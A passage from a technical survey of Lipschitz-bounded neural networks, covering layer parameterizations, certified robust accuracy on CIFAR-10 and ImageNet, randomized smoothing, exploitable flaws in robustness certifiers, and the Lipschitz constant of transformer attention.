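With Ψ = I, B = (1, −1)ᵀ/√2, Aᵀ = [1, 1; 0, 0]/√2 and b = 0, the layer maps x to (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), 0) = (|x|, 0). The matrices √2B and √2Aᵀ each have norm √2, so the product bound is 2.

In a chain of sandwich layers, the last matrix of one layer meets the first matrix of the next, and the two multiply to a single weight matrix,

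Wk = 2 Ψk⁻¹ Bk Aᵀk−1 Ψk−1.

The result is an ordinary feedforward network in which neighbouring weight matrices share parameters, so one matrix can have a large norm if the next compensates. For example, W0 = diag(8, 1/8) followed by ReLU and W1 = diag(1/8, 8) applies ReLU to both inputs, although the product of the two matrices' norms is 64.

Wang and Manchester prove that a feedforward network satisfies the LipSDP condition for a bound γ if and only if its weights have this form. Training can therefore reach every network that satisfies the condition and no others. Like LipSDP, the method excludes some networks that meet the bound. With γ = 1, it excludes the weights of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), although that network computes x and so has Lipschitz constant 1.

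They tested how closely networks approach their bounds by training them to fit a function of one variable that jumps between 0 and 1. The best fit under a bound rises as steeply as the bound allows. Each network had eight hidden layers and about 130,000 parameters. The table gives the steepest slope a search found, as a percentage of the bound.

| Bound | Sandwich | SLL | Orthogonal | AOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
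| 1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 74.1 | 77.2 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 90.5 | 72.8 | 45.2 |
| 10 | 94.0 | 67.9 | 64.5 | 47.9 |

Each AOL and orthogonal layer came within 1 per cent of its limit, so the rest of the slack in those networks' bounds came from composing the layers. In the sandwich network with bound 1, the product of the weight matrices' norms was 65.9.

SLL and sandwich layers both have the form Hx + Gφ(Wᵀx + b) and come from solving the same matrix inequality, with H = I for SLL and H = 0 for the sandwich layer.

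### Several layers inside one residual block

An SLL block has a single layer of neurons beside its shortcut, whereas the residual networks common in image recognition have two or more. Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025), in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, consider blocks of the form

x' = Ax + B wn, where w1 = φ(C1x + b1), ..., wn = φ(Cn wn−1 + bn).

The slope inequalities again combine into the single condition that a symmetric matrix M has no negative eigenvalues. In a plain chain, M links only neighbouring layers, but here the shortcut also links the first layer to the last.

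Their method factors M as LDLᵀ, where L is lower triangular with ones on its diagonal and D is diagonal or block diagonal. For a 2-by-2 matrix [a, b; b, c], the entries of D are a and c − b²/a. M is positive definite exactly when every block of D is. Each block depends only on earlier ones, so a program can choose the weights in order and keep each block positive definite. For ReLU and bound γ, the first block is γ²I − AᵀA. With two or more inner layers, the second is 2Λ1 − Λ1C1D1⁻¹C1ᵀΛ1, where the diagonal matrix Λ1 holds the weights on the first layer's slope inequalities.

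The first block is zero when the shortcut is plain (A = I) and γ = 1. SLL layers have this form, so the strict version of the method can approach them but cannot represent them exactly.

The preprint's formula for the last block omits the cross terms between B and Cn. For a block with one neuron, A = 0.5, C1 = 1 and γ = 1, the printed formula allows 0.5x + 0.7 ReLU(x), whose slope reaches 1.2. With the missing terms restored, the coefficient of ReLU can be at most 0.5, which correctly limits the slope to 1. The factorization is sound, but layers built from the printed formula could exceed their bound. Juston and colleagues report accuracy gains of 3 to 13 per cent over SLL on 121 small data sets, but the comparison is fair only if the trained blocks satisfy the full condition.

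### Layers that contain a loop

In an equilibrium network, the outputs of the neurons feed back into the same neurons. The layer's output is a vector z that solves

z = φ(Wz + Ux + b),

and the network returns Yz plus a constant. A feedforward network is the special case in which W passes signals only from earlier layers to later ones. For a general W there may be no solution, as in the feedback loops at the start of this report. With one neuron and b = 0, the equation is z = ReLU(wz + x):

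- If w = 0.9, the solution is z = 10x for positive x and 0 otherwise.
- If w = 1, there is no solution for positive x.
- If w = 2, there is none for positive x and there are two for negative x, z = 0 and z = −x.

The first condition comes from the small-gain argument and requires the spectral norm of W to be below 1. The right-hand side is then a contraction, so by Banach's theorem there is exactly one solution. This condition excludes the scalar case w = −5, even though z = x/6 is the only solution there for positive x.

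The slope inequality gives a weaker requirement, that for some diagonal Λ with positive entries

2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ is positive definite.

Suppose two vectors solve the equation for the same x, and let Δz be their difference. The neurons' inputs then differ by WΔz, and the weighted slope inequalities give ΔzᵀΛ(WΔz − Δz) ≥ 0. The left side is −1/2 times the quadratic form of the matrix above, evaluated at Δz, so Δz is zero. The same estimate, applied to vectors that nearly solve the equation, proves that a solution exists. For one neuron the condition is w < 1, which is necessary as well as sufficient.

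Repeatedly substituting z into the right-hand side may fail to find a solution even when one exists. For w = −5 and x = 1, starting from z = 0, the result alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Moving z only 0.3 of the way toward the new value at each step converges, because the error shrinks by at least a fifth each time.

LipSDP's matrix inequality extends to these networks, with 2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ as its middle block. A single inequality can therefore guarantee both that the solution exists and that the Lipschitz bound holds. For the one-neuron layer, the inequality gives a bound of 1/(1 − w), which is the true constant when w is between 0 and 1.

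Max Revay, Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester gave a direct map for this condition in 2020. One can construct such a map by choosing U, Y and Λ freely, together with any matrix V and any skew-symmetric matrix S, and setting

P = VVᵀ + εI + (ΛUUᵀΛ + YᵀY)/γ
W = I − Λ⁻¹(P/2 + S),

with a small ε > 0. Then 2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ = P, which is large enough to prove the bound γ. The construction is simpler than for sandwich layers because W can be any full matrix. In a feedforward network most blocks of W must be zero, and the parameterization has to preserve those zeros.

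The three later extended the method to recurrent equilibrium networks, which also carry a state from one time step to the next. The bound then limits the network's incremental gain over time. According to Wang and Manchester, the earlier methods do not scale to large deep networks. Equilibrium networks also require solving an equation for every input.

### What the constraint costs

A limit on the Lipschitz constant does not restrict a classifier if only the predicted classes matter. Dividing all scores of a network with Lipschitz constant L by L gives a network with constant 1, the same predictions and the same certified radii. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use a similar argument for Lyapunov functions, which remain valid after multiplication by any positive constant. They acknowledge that bounded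 networks are less expressive than unconstrained ones. Much of this loss comes from how a network enforces the bound, because a particular design may be unable to represent every function that satisfies it.

The standard example of a function with slope at most 1 that a ReLU network cannot compute when every weight matrix has norm at most 1 is |x|. Its slope has size 1 everywhere except at 0, so a small change in x must keep its full length through every layer. A ReLU that outputs zero removes its part of the change. So on the interval from −1 to 1, every neuron in the first layer whose input depends on x must be active throughout. The first layer is then linear on this interval, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer, so the whole network is linear there and cannot equal |x|. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) does equal |x|, but both its weight matrices have norm √2, and dividing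 each by √2 to meet the limit gives |x|/2.

In 2019 Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse repaired this with GroupSort, which only rearranges the entries of a small change, so the change keeps its length. With groups of two, |x| takes three steps, and both matrices have norm 1:

1. Multiply x by (1, −1)/√2, which gives (x, −x)/√2.
2. Sort the pair, which gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2.
3. Multiply by the row (1, −1)/√2, which gives |x|.

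They also proved that GroupSort networks with suitable norm limits can approximate every Lipschitz function with the same bound on a closed, bounded region. The proof uses these networks' ability to compute the maximum and minimum of two functions. For any two points x and y, some network agrees with the target function f at both. For a fixed x and any ε > 0, the minimum of such networks over finitely many well-chosen y equals f at x and is nowhere more than ε above f. The maximum of these minima over finitely many well-chosen x is then within ε of f everywhere.

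Brau and colleagues point out that the theorem holds for the maximum norm and does not carry over immediately to Euclidean length. Taking the maximum of two networks requires running them side by side. If each output moves by at most 1, the pair also moves by at most 1 in the maximum norm, but it can move by √2 in Euclidean length.

Residual layers solve the problem while keeping the ReLU activation. The one-neuron SLL layer already computes −|x|. With W = (1, −1)ᵀ/√2, T = 1 and b = 0, an SLL layer also sorts a pair, as GroupSort does. If x1 > x2, it subtracts (x1 − x2) from the first entry and adds it to the second, which swaps them. Otherwise it leaves them unchanged.

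In 2025 Davide Murari, Takashi Furuya and Carola-Bibiane Schönlieb proved that residual ReLU networks with Lipschitz constant 1 can approximate every single-output function with Lipschitz constant 1 on any closed, bounded region. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for functions with several outputs, such as a classifier that scores ten classes. The theorem also does not specify how large the network must be or establish whether gradient descent will find it.

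## Certified accuracy from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

A certified radius is the top class's lead over the runner-up, divided by √2 L. If a network's layers fix the bound L at 1, training can enlarge the radius only by widening the lead. Certified robust accuracy (CRA) is the percentage of test images that a network classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on undisturbed images.

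Most papers report CRA at Euclidean radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A disturbance of length 36/255, or 0.14, can change one colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about two-thirds of a step each. An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so a disturbance of the same length, spread evenly, changes each by less than a tenth of a step.

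### Training for a wide lead

A larger lead on one image can mean a smaller lead on another. If two images of different classes are a distance of 1 apart and the network classifies both correctly, their certified radii add up to at most 1. The loss function determines how training makes this trade-off.

Lipschitz-margin training demands a lead of at least m = √2 L ε, where ε is the target radius. In 2022 Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert added a temperature t. They subtract m from the correct class's score, divide all scores by t, compute the usual loss and multiply it by t. With two classes and a lead M, the loss is

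t ln(1 + e^((m − M)/t)).

For ε = 36/255 and L = 1, the required lead m is 0.2. Suppose one image is misclassified, with M = −0.2, and another has M = 0.6, three times the required lead. At temperature t = 0.1, the loss pushes up the misclassified image's lead with strength 0.98 and the other image's lead with strength 0.02. At t = 1, the strengths are 0.60 and 0.40, so training keeps widening leads that are already sufficient. Accordingly, Brau and colleagues note that a higher temperature improves CRA at large radii and lowers clean accuracy.

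GloRo, a 2021 method by Klas Leino, Zifan Wang and Matt Fredrikson, adds an extra class that means "not certified". Its score is the runner-up's score plus √2 L ε, so it is the highest when the top class's lead over the runner-up is too small to certify the image at radius ε. Training uses the ordinary loss on all the classes, including the extra one. Since the extra class is never the right answer, the network learns to keep its score below that of the correct class.

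EMMA (2023) adjusts the offset for each image according to the runner-up class. A picture of a cat then needs a wide lead over "dog", if that is the closest competitor, but not over "lorry". The logit-annealing loss (2025) puts less weight on images whose lead comfortably exceeds the target, so that training concentrates on the rest.

### Five years on CIFAR-10

The table gives percentages for networks trained without generated images, as Hu and colleagues compiled them.

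| Network | Year | Parameters | Clean | CRA at 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 2021 | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL | 2022 | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 2023 | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 2024 | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 2025 | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, small | 2026 | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
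| LipNeXt, large | 2026 | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

LiResNet's training estimates the norm of each residual block by power iteration and penalizes the product of these norms, rather than fixing the network's Lipschitz bound at 1.

Bo-Han Lai and others introduced BRONet in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). Its layers use the matrix

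Q = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V holds free parameters. The factor V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space that the columns of V span. Q therefore reverses that part of the vector and leaves the rest alone, which preserves its length. For convolutions, BRONet applies the formula at each frequency, as Cayley layers do. Lai's group left the first few layers merely regularized, because the network trained better that way.

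LipNeXt, published in January 2026, has the highest certified accuracy at 36/255, but the ranking changes with the radius. The large version certifies 2 points more than the small one at 36/255 and 2.6 points fewer at 108/255. AOL still has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, though its clean accuracy is 13 points below that of the large LipNeXt. Hu and colleagues name AOL as the only exception to LipNeXt's lead, but SLL is also ahead of LipNeXt at that radius. LipNeXt leads by more on harder datasets. At 36/255, the large version beats BRONet by 3.9 points on CIFAR-100 and by 6.0 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The October 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues describes no newer image-classification architecture.

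### How LipNeXt keeps its matrices orthogonal

Cayley and BRONet layers compute an orthogonal matrix from free parameters at every training step. LipNeXt instead stores the orthogonal matrix X and updates it directly, keeping it orthogonal.

An ordinary gradient step would not do this. If X = I, the gradient is G = [0, 1; 0, 0] and the learning rate η is 0.1, the step gives [1, −0.1; 0, 1], which has norm 1.05. LipNeXt's method keeps only the skew-symmetric part of XᵀG,

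A = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2,

and replaces X with X exp(−ηA). In the example this is a rotation by 2.9 degrees. The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so the constraint survives the step.

The matrix exponential takes a lot of computation, but large networks train with learning rates around 0.001, so each update is small and a short series is enough. LipNeXt uses I + A + A²/2 when the Frobenius norm of the update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, and adds one or two more terms for larger updates. With three terms, an update can stretch a vector by at most 2 parts in 10 million. Ten thousand such updates could add up to 0.2 per cent, so once per pass through the data the program computes the singular values of X and resets them all to 1.

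Hu and colleagues also adapted Lookahead, which steadies training by averaging the current weights with those from several steps earlier. The average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal. For example, the average of the identity and a quarter turn shrinks every vector to 71 per cent of its length. LipNeXt instead returns to the earlier matrix and applies half of the accumulated rotation. Omitting either safeguard lowered CRA on CIFAR-10 by almost a point. In total, the method adds at most five matrix multiplications to each update.

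### Shifts instead of convolutions

Brau and colleagues know of no similar update for convolution filters, so LipNeXt does not use such filters. Its design draws on depthwise convolutions, which apply a separate small filter to each channel. Hu and colleagues state that, on an image whose edges wrap around, such a filter preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. A filter like this only shifts the image and perhaps reverses its sign.

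A filter that preserves distances must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself, because its responses to single bright pixels at different positions must stay perpendicular. Suppose a one-row filter has more than one non-zero weight, with a the leftmost and b the rightmost. If a copy is shifted until its left end lies under the right end of the original, the two overlap only at a and b, so their dot product is ab, which is not zero. A one-row filter that preserves distances can therefore have only one non-zero weight.

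This argument requires the filter to be no wider than about half the image, a condition missing from the published theorem. For example, the filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves every length on a ring of three pixels but amplifies some wave patterns by a factor of 1.22 on a wide image. The missing condition does not affect LipNeXt's bound, because a shift preserves lengths on an image of any size.

A LipNeXt block performs these steps:

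1. Add a learned number to each pixel position, so that the network can tell positions apart.
2. Mix the channels with an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift a sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions and leave the other three-quarters in place.
4. Undo the mixing with Rᵀ, so that each block shifts different combinations of channels.
5. Multiply by a second orthogonal matrix M, add a constant, and take the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels.

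After the last block, the network takes the Euclidean length of each channel over all pixels and passes these lengths to the classifier. No step can increase the distance between two inputs. Taking the absolute value of half the channels would be equivalent to MaxMin, the activation that sorts pairs, because rotating a pair (x1, x2) to (x1 − x2, x1 + x2)/√2, taking the absolute value of the first entry and rotating back gives the larger number followed by the smaller.

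The shifts are the only way for information to move between pixels before the final step. Without them, CRA at 36/255 fell from 73.2 to 53.6 per cent. Shifting every channel also lowered it, to 67.4 per cent.

### Generated images

Large bounded networks overfit. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt further on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose but CRA fell. Following earlier work, they added training images from a diffusion model, which learns to generate new images resembling the training set. With these, a LipNeXt of 512 million parameters reached a clean accuracy of 92.7 per cent and a CRA of 81.7 per cent at 36/255 and 55.8 per cent at 108/255.

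Generated images changed the results more than the type of layer did. Adding them alone raised BRONet's CRA at 36/255 by 7.7 points. Lai's group compared seven kinds of layer in networks of 59 to 83 million parameters, all trained with generated data, and CRA ranged only from 76.4 to 78.3 per cent. Cayley layers scored 77.7 per cent, about 16 points above their 2021 result and 0.6 below BRONet's. Much of the progress since 2021 therefore came from architecture, loss and data, and relatively little from better orthogonal layers.

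Adding training data brings diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert, who found that on CIFAR-10 each doubling of the training set raised CRA by about 5 per cent.

### ImageNet with billions of parameters

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and Lipschitz-bounded networks long performed badly on it. A LipNeXt block contains two square matrices with one row per channel, so 32 blocks with 5,792 channels have about 2.1 billion parameters.

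| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | CRA at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 |

Hu and colleagues claim an improvement of 3 per cent at this radius, which holds against BRONet trained without generated images. Against BRONet trained with them, the larger LipNeXt leads by 0.5 points with more than 20 times as many parameters, and the smaller LipNeXt is behind. LipNeXt's clean accuracy is still 4.7 points higher. It was trained without generated images in these runs and might also gain from them.

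LipNeXt also runs faster than its parameter count suggests. On eight H100 processors, one pass through ImageNet takes 8.9 minutes for the 1-billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for the 86-million-parameter BRONet. LipNeXt trains stably with 16-bit numbers, whereas BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers at higher precision. LiResNet sometimes overflowed in the 16-bit format.

At radius 1, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt has a CRA of 22.4 per cent, 8 points above LiResNet's 14.2. Hu and colleagues give no BRONet result at this radius, so the comparison is only with LiResNet, which has 51 million parameters. They trained a separate LipNeXt for radius 1, and its clean accuracy is 41.0 per cent, 16 points below that of the model trained for 36/255. Both models are far less accurate on clean images than an ordinary ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters and a clean accuracy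 of roughly 76 per cent.

Larger models may reduce it. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide, which multiplies its parameters by 16, raised CRA at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. Adding depth helped only up to 64 blocks.

### Randomized smoothing at the same radius

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the two leading approaches to certification against Euclidean disturbances. Smoothing works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the majority vote.

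Smoothing also rests on a Lipschitz constant. Let pA and pB be the probabilities that a noisy copy falls into the top two classes, and let Ψ⁻¹ be the inverse of the normal distribution function, so that Ψ⁻¹(0.977) = 2. As a function of the image, Ψ⁻¹(pA) has Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ, however erratic the original classifier. The certified radius is therefore

(σ/2) (Ψ⁻¹(pA) − Ψ⁻¹(pB)).

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.977 and pB = 0.023, it is 1.

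The user can only estimate these probabilities by sampling. Even if all n noisy copies receive the same class, the user can be 99.9 per cent confident only that pA is at least 0.001^(1/n). For σ = 0.5, this limits the radius to 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.23 with 1,000 and 1.60 with 10,000. Hu and colleagues object that the certificate has up to a 0.1 per cent chance of being false in typical use, and that it takes so much computation that most tests have used 1,000 images or fewer.

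Smoothing nevertheless achieves much higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt on ImageNet at radius 1. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter reached 37 per cent in 2019. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and others reached about 54 per cent by using a diffusion model to remove the added noise from each copy before classifying it. LipNeXt reaches 22.4 per cent, but its certificate is deterministic and needs only one pass through the network.

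*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports making smoothing almost ten times faster by calculating how noise spreads through a locally linear approximation of the network.

The difference in speed matters most for networks that label every pixel of an image. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, certified street scenes of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in under 0.1 seconds each, about 600 times faster than smoothing, with comparable certificates. Each pixel has its own certified radius. Together, the score changes at all pixels form a vector of length at most Lε, so an attacker with a disturbance of length ε can flip the labels of a set of pixels only if the squares of their radii add up to at most ε². If the smallest radii are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and ε is 0.3, the attacker can flip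 at most two pixels, because 0.01 + 0.04 is below 0.09 but 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 is above it.

### Robustness without a certificate

Adversarial training, the usual defence, trains a network on images that an attack has altered. It gives no guarantee, so researchers can only attack the finished network and count the images it still classifies correctly. Brau and colleagues put the current record on CIFAR-10 at 74 per cent, from a network trained on 300 million generated images. The attacks in that test may change every pixel value by up to 8/255, and such a change can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, so the record is not comparable with the CRA figures above.

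A closer comparison is with a network that Zekai Wang and others trained in 2023, which withstood attacks of Euclidean length 128/255 on about 85 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images. LipNeXt's best CRA at the smaller radius of 108/255 is 55.8 per cent. The gap may arise because the attacks missed some adversarial examples, because LipNeXt's certificates understate its robustness, or because the constraint on its layers makes it less accurate near the test images.

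### False certificates

All these certificates assume that L is a true upper bound and that the program computes it correctly. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable flaws in the published GloRo certifier:

- A bug in the power iteration produced far too small a bound for layers with small weights. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary network for handwritten digits, repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next. This leaves the network's function unchanged. The program then reported a CRA of 98.42 per cent at radius 1.58, but the group found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.
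- The program certified any input for which all class scores were equal. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such an input, and the program will certify it at every radius.
- Rounding turned the Lipschitz bound of a network with tiny weights into 0.

Even with the bugs fixed, power iteration would underestimate the spectral norm and so inflate the radius. Tobler and colleagues replaced it with Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. Gram iteration repeatedly replaces a matrix, initially W, with the product of its transpose and itself. Each round squares every singular value, so the largest soon dominates. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so taking the square root of the Frobenius norm n times after n rounds gives an upper bound on ‖W‖.

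For diag(3, 0.5), the bound is 3.041 before any rounds, 3.0006 after one and 3.0000002 after two. Convergence is slowest when all singular values are equal, as in an orthogonal matrix. For an orthogonal matrix with 512 rows, the bound starts at 22.6 and is within 0.08 per cent of the true norm, 1, after 12 rounds.

The group wrote the certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a formal specification. Dafny proved that the program certifies an output only if no input within the radius changes the class. The program calculates with exact fractions, and where it truncates a number it adds the error to the bound. On the digits it certified 95.74 per cent of outputs at radius 0.3, against 95.76 for the unverified program. On CIFAR-10 the verified CRA at 36/255 was 35.95 per cent. This figure is low mainly because the certifier can handle only fully connected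 ReLU networks without bias terms, which classified only 57.7 per cent of the images correctly.

The proof also assumes that the network computes exactly, but real networks round their results. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, showed how an attacker who supplies the weights can exploit this. He added a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer. The two cancel in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so the rounding errors can be as large as the differences between scores. The altered network still classified 98.33 per cent of the digits correctly, and the verified certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images at radius 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. The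 same search found no false certificates for ordinary networks.

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are. Murray therefore separately bounds the rounding error over the whole ball of possible inputs and requires the lead to exceed Lε plus that bound. He proved the theory in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the certifier that implements it is unverified Python code. By running Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and tracking the error, he cut the time to compute the CIFAR-10 network's norms from tens of hours to 19.5 seconds.

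The extra requirement lowered CRA on the digits only from 95.40 to 95.17 per cent. On CIFAR-10 it lowered CRA from 35.95 to 16.96 per cent, because the error limit grows with the norm of the input, and CIFAR-10 images have large norms compared with the radius. Checking each image in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment raised CRA to 27.52 per cent. With a 16-bit format, Murray's method certified nothing.

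LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit format, and Brau and colleagues warn that its bound depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. LipNeXt's 32 blocks apply 96 orthogonal matrices in a row. If each had a norm of 1.001 instead of 1, the bound on the whole network would rise by 10 per cent.

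## Transformers and the Lipschitz constant of attention

Every bound so far assumes that each layer's weights are the same for every input. The attention layers in transformers, the networks behind today's language models, break this assumption.

An attention layer receives one vector for each token, which is a word or part of a word, and returns one vector for each token. For token i it computes a score against every token j, the dot product of a query Qxi and a key Kxj, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for token i is the average of the values Vx1, ..., Vxn with these weights:

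yi = Σ Pij V xj, where Pij = exp(sij) / Σk exp(sik) and sij = (Qxi)·(Kxj)/√d.

Q, K and V are learned matrices and d is the length of the queries. The layer multiplies the input by a matrix of weights Pij, which depend on the input.

### Sensitivity that grows with the input

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this layer has no finite Lipschitz constant in any p-norm, including the Euclidean and maximum norms. To see why, consider three tokens that are single numbers, 0, R and −R, with Q = K = V = 1. The first token's scores are all zero, so it gives each token a weight of 1/3 and outputs 0.

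If the first token moves slightly above 0, its score against R rises and its score against −R falls, so the average shifts towards R. For R = 10, a move of 0.1 shifts the output to 5.76, an amplification of 58. At 0 the output's rate of change is (2R² + 1)/3, which is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. The rate grows as R² because moving the token by about 1/R takes the weights from equal to lopsided, which moves the output by about R.

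In the general proof, the rate of change contains the variance of the tokens, which is unbounded. Kim and colleagues also show that adding bias terms to the queries and keys does not solve this problem.

### Bounded inputs

If every token's vector has length at most R, attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for n tokens it is at most

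√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n), where A = KᵀQ/√d.

With ‖V‖ = ‖A‖ = 1, R = 10 and 100 tokens, the bound is about 3,470. Doubling R quadruples the bound, and using ten times as many tokens multiplies it by about 3.2 (√10).

Some dependence on √n is unavoidable in the Euclidean norm. If all n tokens attend almost entirely to one of them, moving that token by 1 moves every output by about 1, so the n outputs together move by about √n. By contrast, if all tokens are identical and V = I, small changes do not grow.

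Castin and colleagues measured the local sensitivity of attention layers in the language models BERT and GPT-2 on passages of up to 100 tokens. On real text, sensitivity usually grew roughly as the fourth root of the length. On inputs they built to be difficult, it grew as the square root, as the bound predicts. In the trained GPT-2, it could grow even faster on real text, apparently because longer passages also had larger token vectors.

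Real transformers bound the inputs to attention by first rescaling each token with a normalization layer. RMSNorm, for example, divides a vector by its length and multiplies it by a learned scale. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) adds that a model's input space is finite, so assuming bounded inputs is a mild restriction in practice.

But normalization has its own gain. In two dimensions, RMSNorm with scale 1 sends (0.001, 0) to (1.41, 0) and (0, 0.001) to (0, 1.41). The inputs are 0.0014 apart and the outputs are 2 apart, an amplification of about 1,400. Inputs closer to zero give larger factors. Castin and colleagues suggest bounding RMSNorm and attention together by applying their formula with R = 1, but that leaves out RMSNorm's gain. Programs usually add a small constant to the divisor, which makes the gain finite but still large.

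Kim and colleagues raise two more objections to relying on bounded inputs. We can know that a Lipschitz constant exists without knowing its size, and each layer's inputs lie in a different set, which depends on all the layers before it. Squashing the inputs into a fixed range would solve the second problem, but gradients can vanish where the squashing function flattens out.

### Distances and cosines in place of dot products

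Kim and colleagues instead changed the score to the negative squared distance between query and key, so tokens far from the query receive exponentially small weights. Their L2 attention must use the same matrix for queries and keys, which makes each token its own nearest neighbour and limits how much weight distant tokens can take.

In the example with tokens 0, R and −R, the first output now changes at most about 1.65 times as fast as the first token, whatever R is. The rate can be higher with more tokens, because many small weights can add up to a large one. With 1,000 other tokens, half at 2.63 and half at −2.63, their combined weight equals the first token's own weight, and the rate is about 7.4.

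The proven bound therefore rises with sequence length. For a single head of width 1 (a head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel) and weights of norm 1, it is:

| Tokens | Bound in the maximum norm | Bound in Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 | 17 |
| 100 | 11.5 | 115 |
| 1,000 | 18.7 | 591 |

The group tested L2 attention on predicting English text character by character, with a fixed learning rate. Ordinary transformers failed to train beyond 10 layers. Those with L2 attention trained stably up to 18 layers, the most that fitted on one processor, and their best test loss was 1.008, against 1.017 for dot-product attention. Dividing each attention layer by the bound on its Lipschitz constant made it a contraction. The layer plus its shortcut is then invertible, by the same fixed-point argument that gives a feedback loop a unique solution. This version needed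 more layers and reached a test loss of 1.029.

*LipsFormer* (Xianbiao Qi and others, 2023), a transformer for images, replaces more of the standard design. Its attention scores depend on the cosine of the angle between query and key, which cannot exceed 1 however long the vectors are. Its normalization, CenterNorm, subtracts the mean of each vector, as the usual layer normalization does, but does not divide by the standard deviation. Learned weights shrink what each layer adds to its shortcut.

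The cosine still divides by the vectors' lengths, so a small constant ε must keep the divisor away from zero. The Lipschitz bound contains the factor 1/√ε, which is 1,000 for ε = 0.000001. The official code sets ε to 0, so the theorem gives no finite bound for it.

### Capping the weights after every step

LipsFormer does not limit its weight matrices during training. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited theirs in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, with models of up to 145 million parameters. They measure a token's vector by its RMS size, the square root of the average squared entry, and a sequence by the largest RMS size among its tokens. Averaging tokens never increases the size of a change in this norm, so the factor √n disappears.

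They also changed the architecture:

- Each of the N shortcuts computes (1 − 1/N)x + (1/N)·block(x), a weighted average like the one in Parseval networks, but with fixed weights.
- Attention divides its scores by d instead of √d. Two vectors of RMS size 1 can have a dot product as large as d, so this keeps the scores between −1 and 1. A further factor of 1/3 accounts for the query, key and value all changing at once.
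- The activation function is GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, divided by its steepest slope, 1.1289.
- The network has no normalization layers.

The remaining step is to stop the weight matrices from growing, which depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The common optimizer AdamW does not limit the spectral norm of an update. Muon orthogonalizes each update, which makes its singular values nearly equal, so the learning rate η limits how much any matrix's norm can grow in one step. Ordinary weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a fraction λη per step, is then enough to cap the norm at 1/λ, where shrinkage and growth balance.

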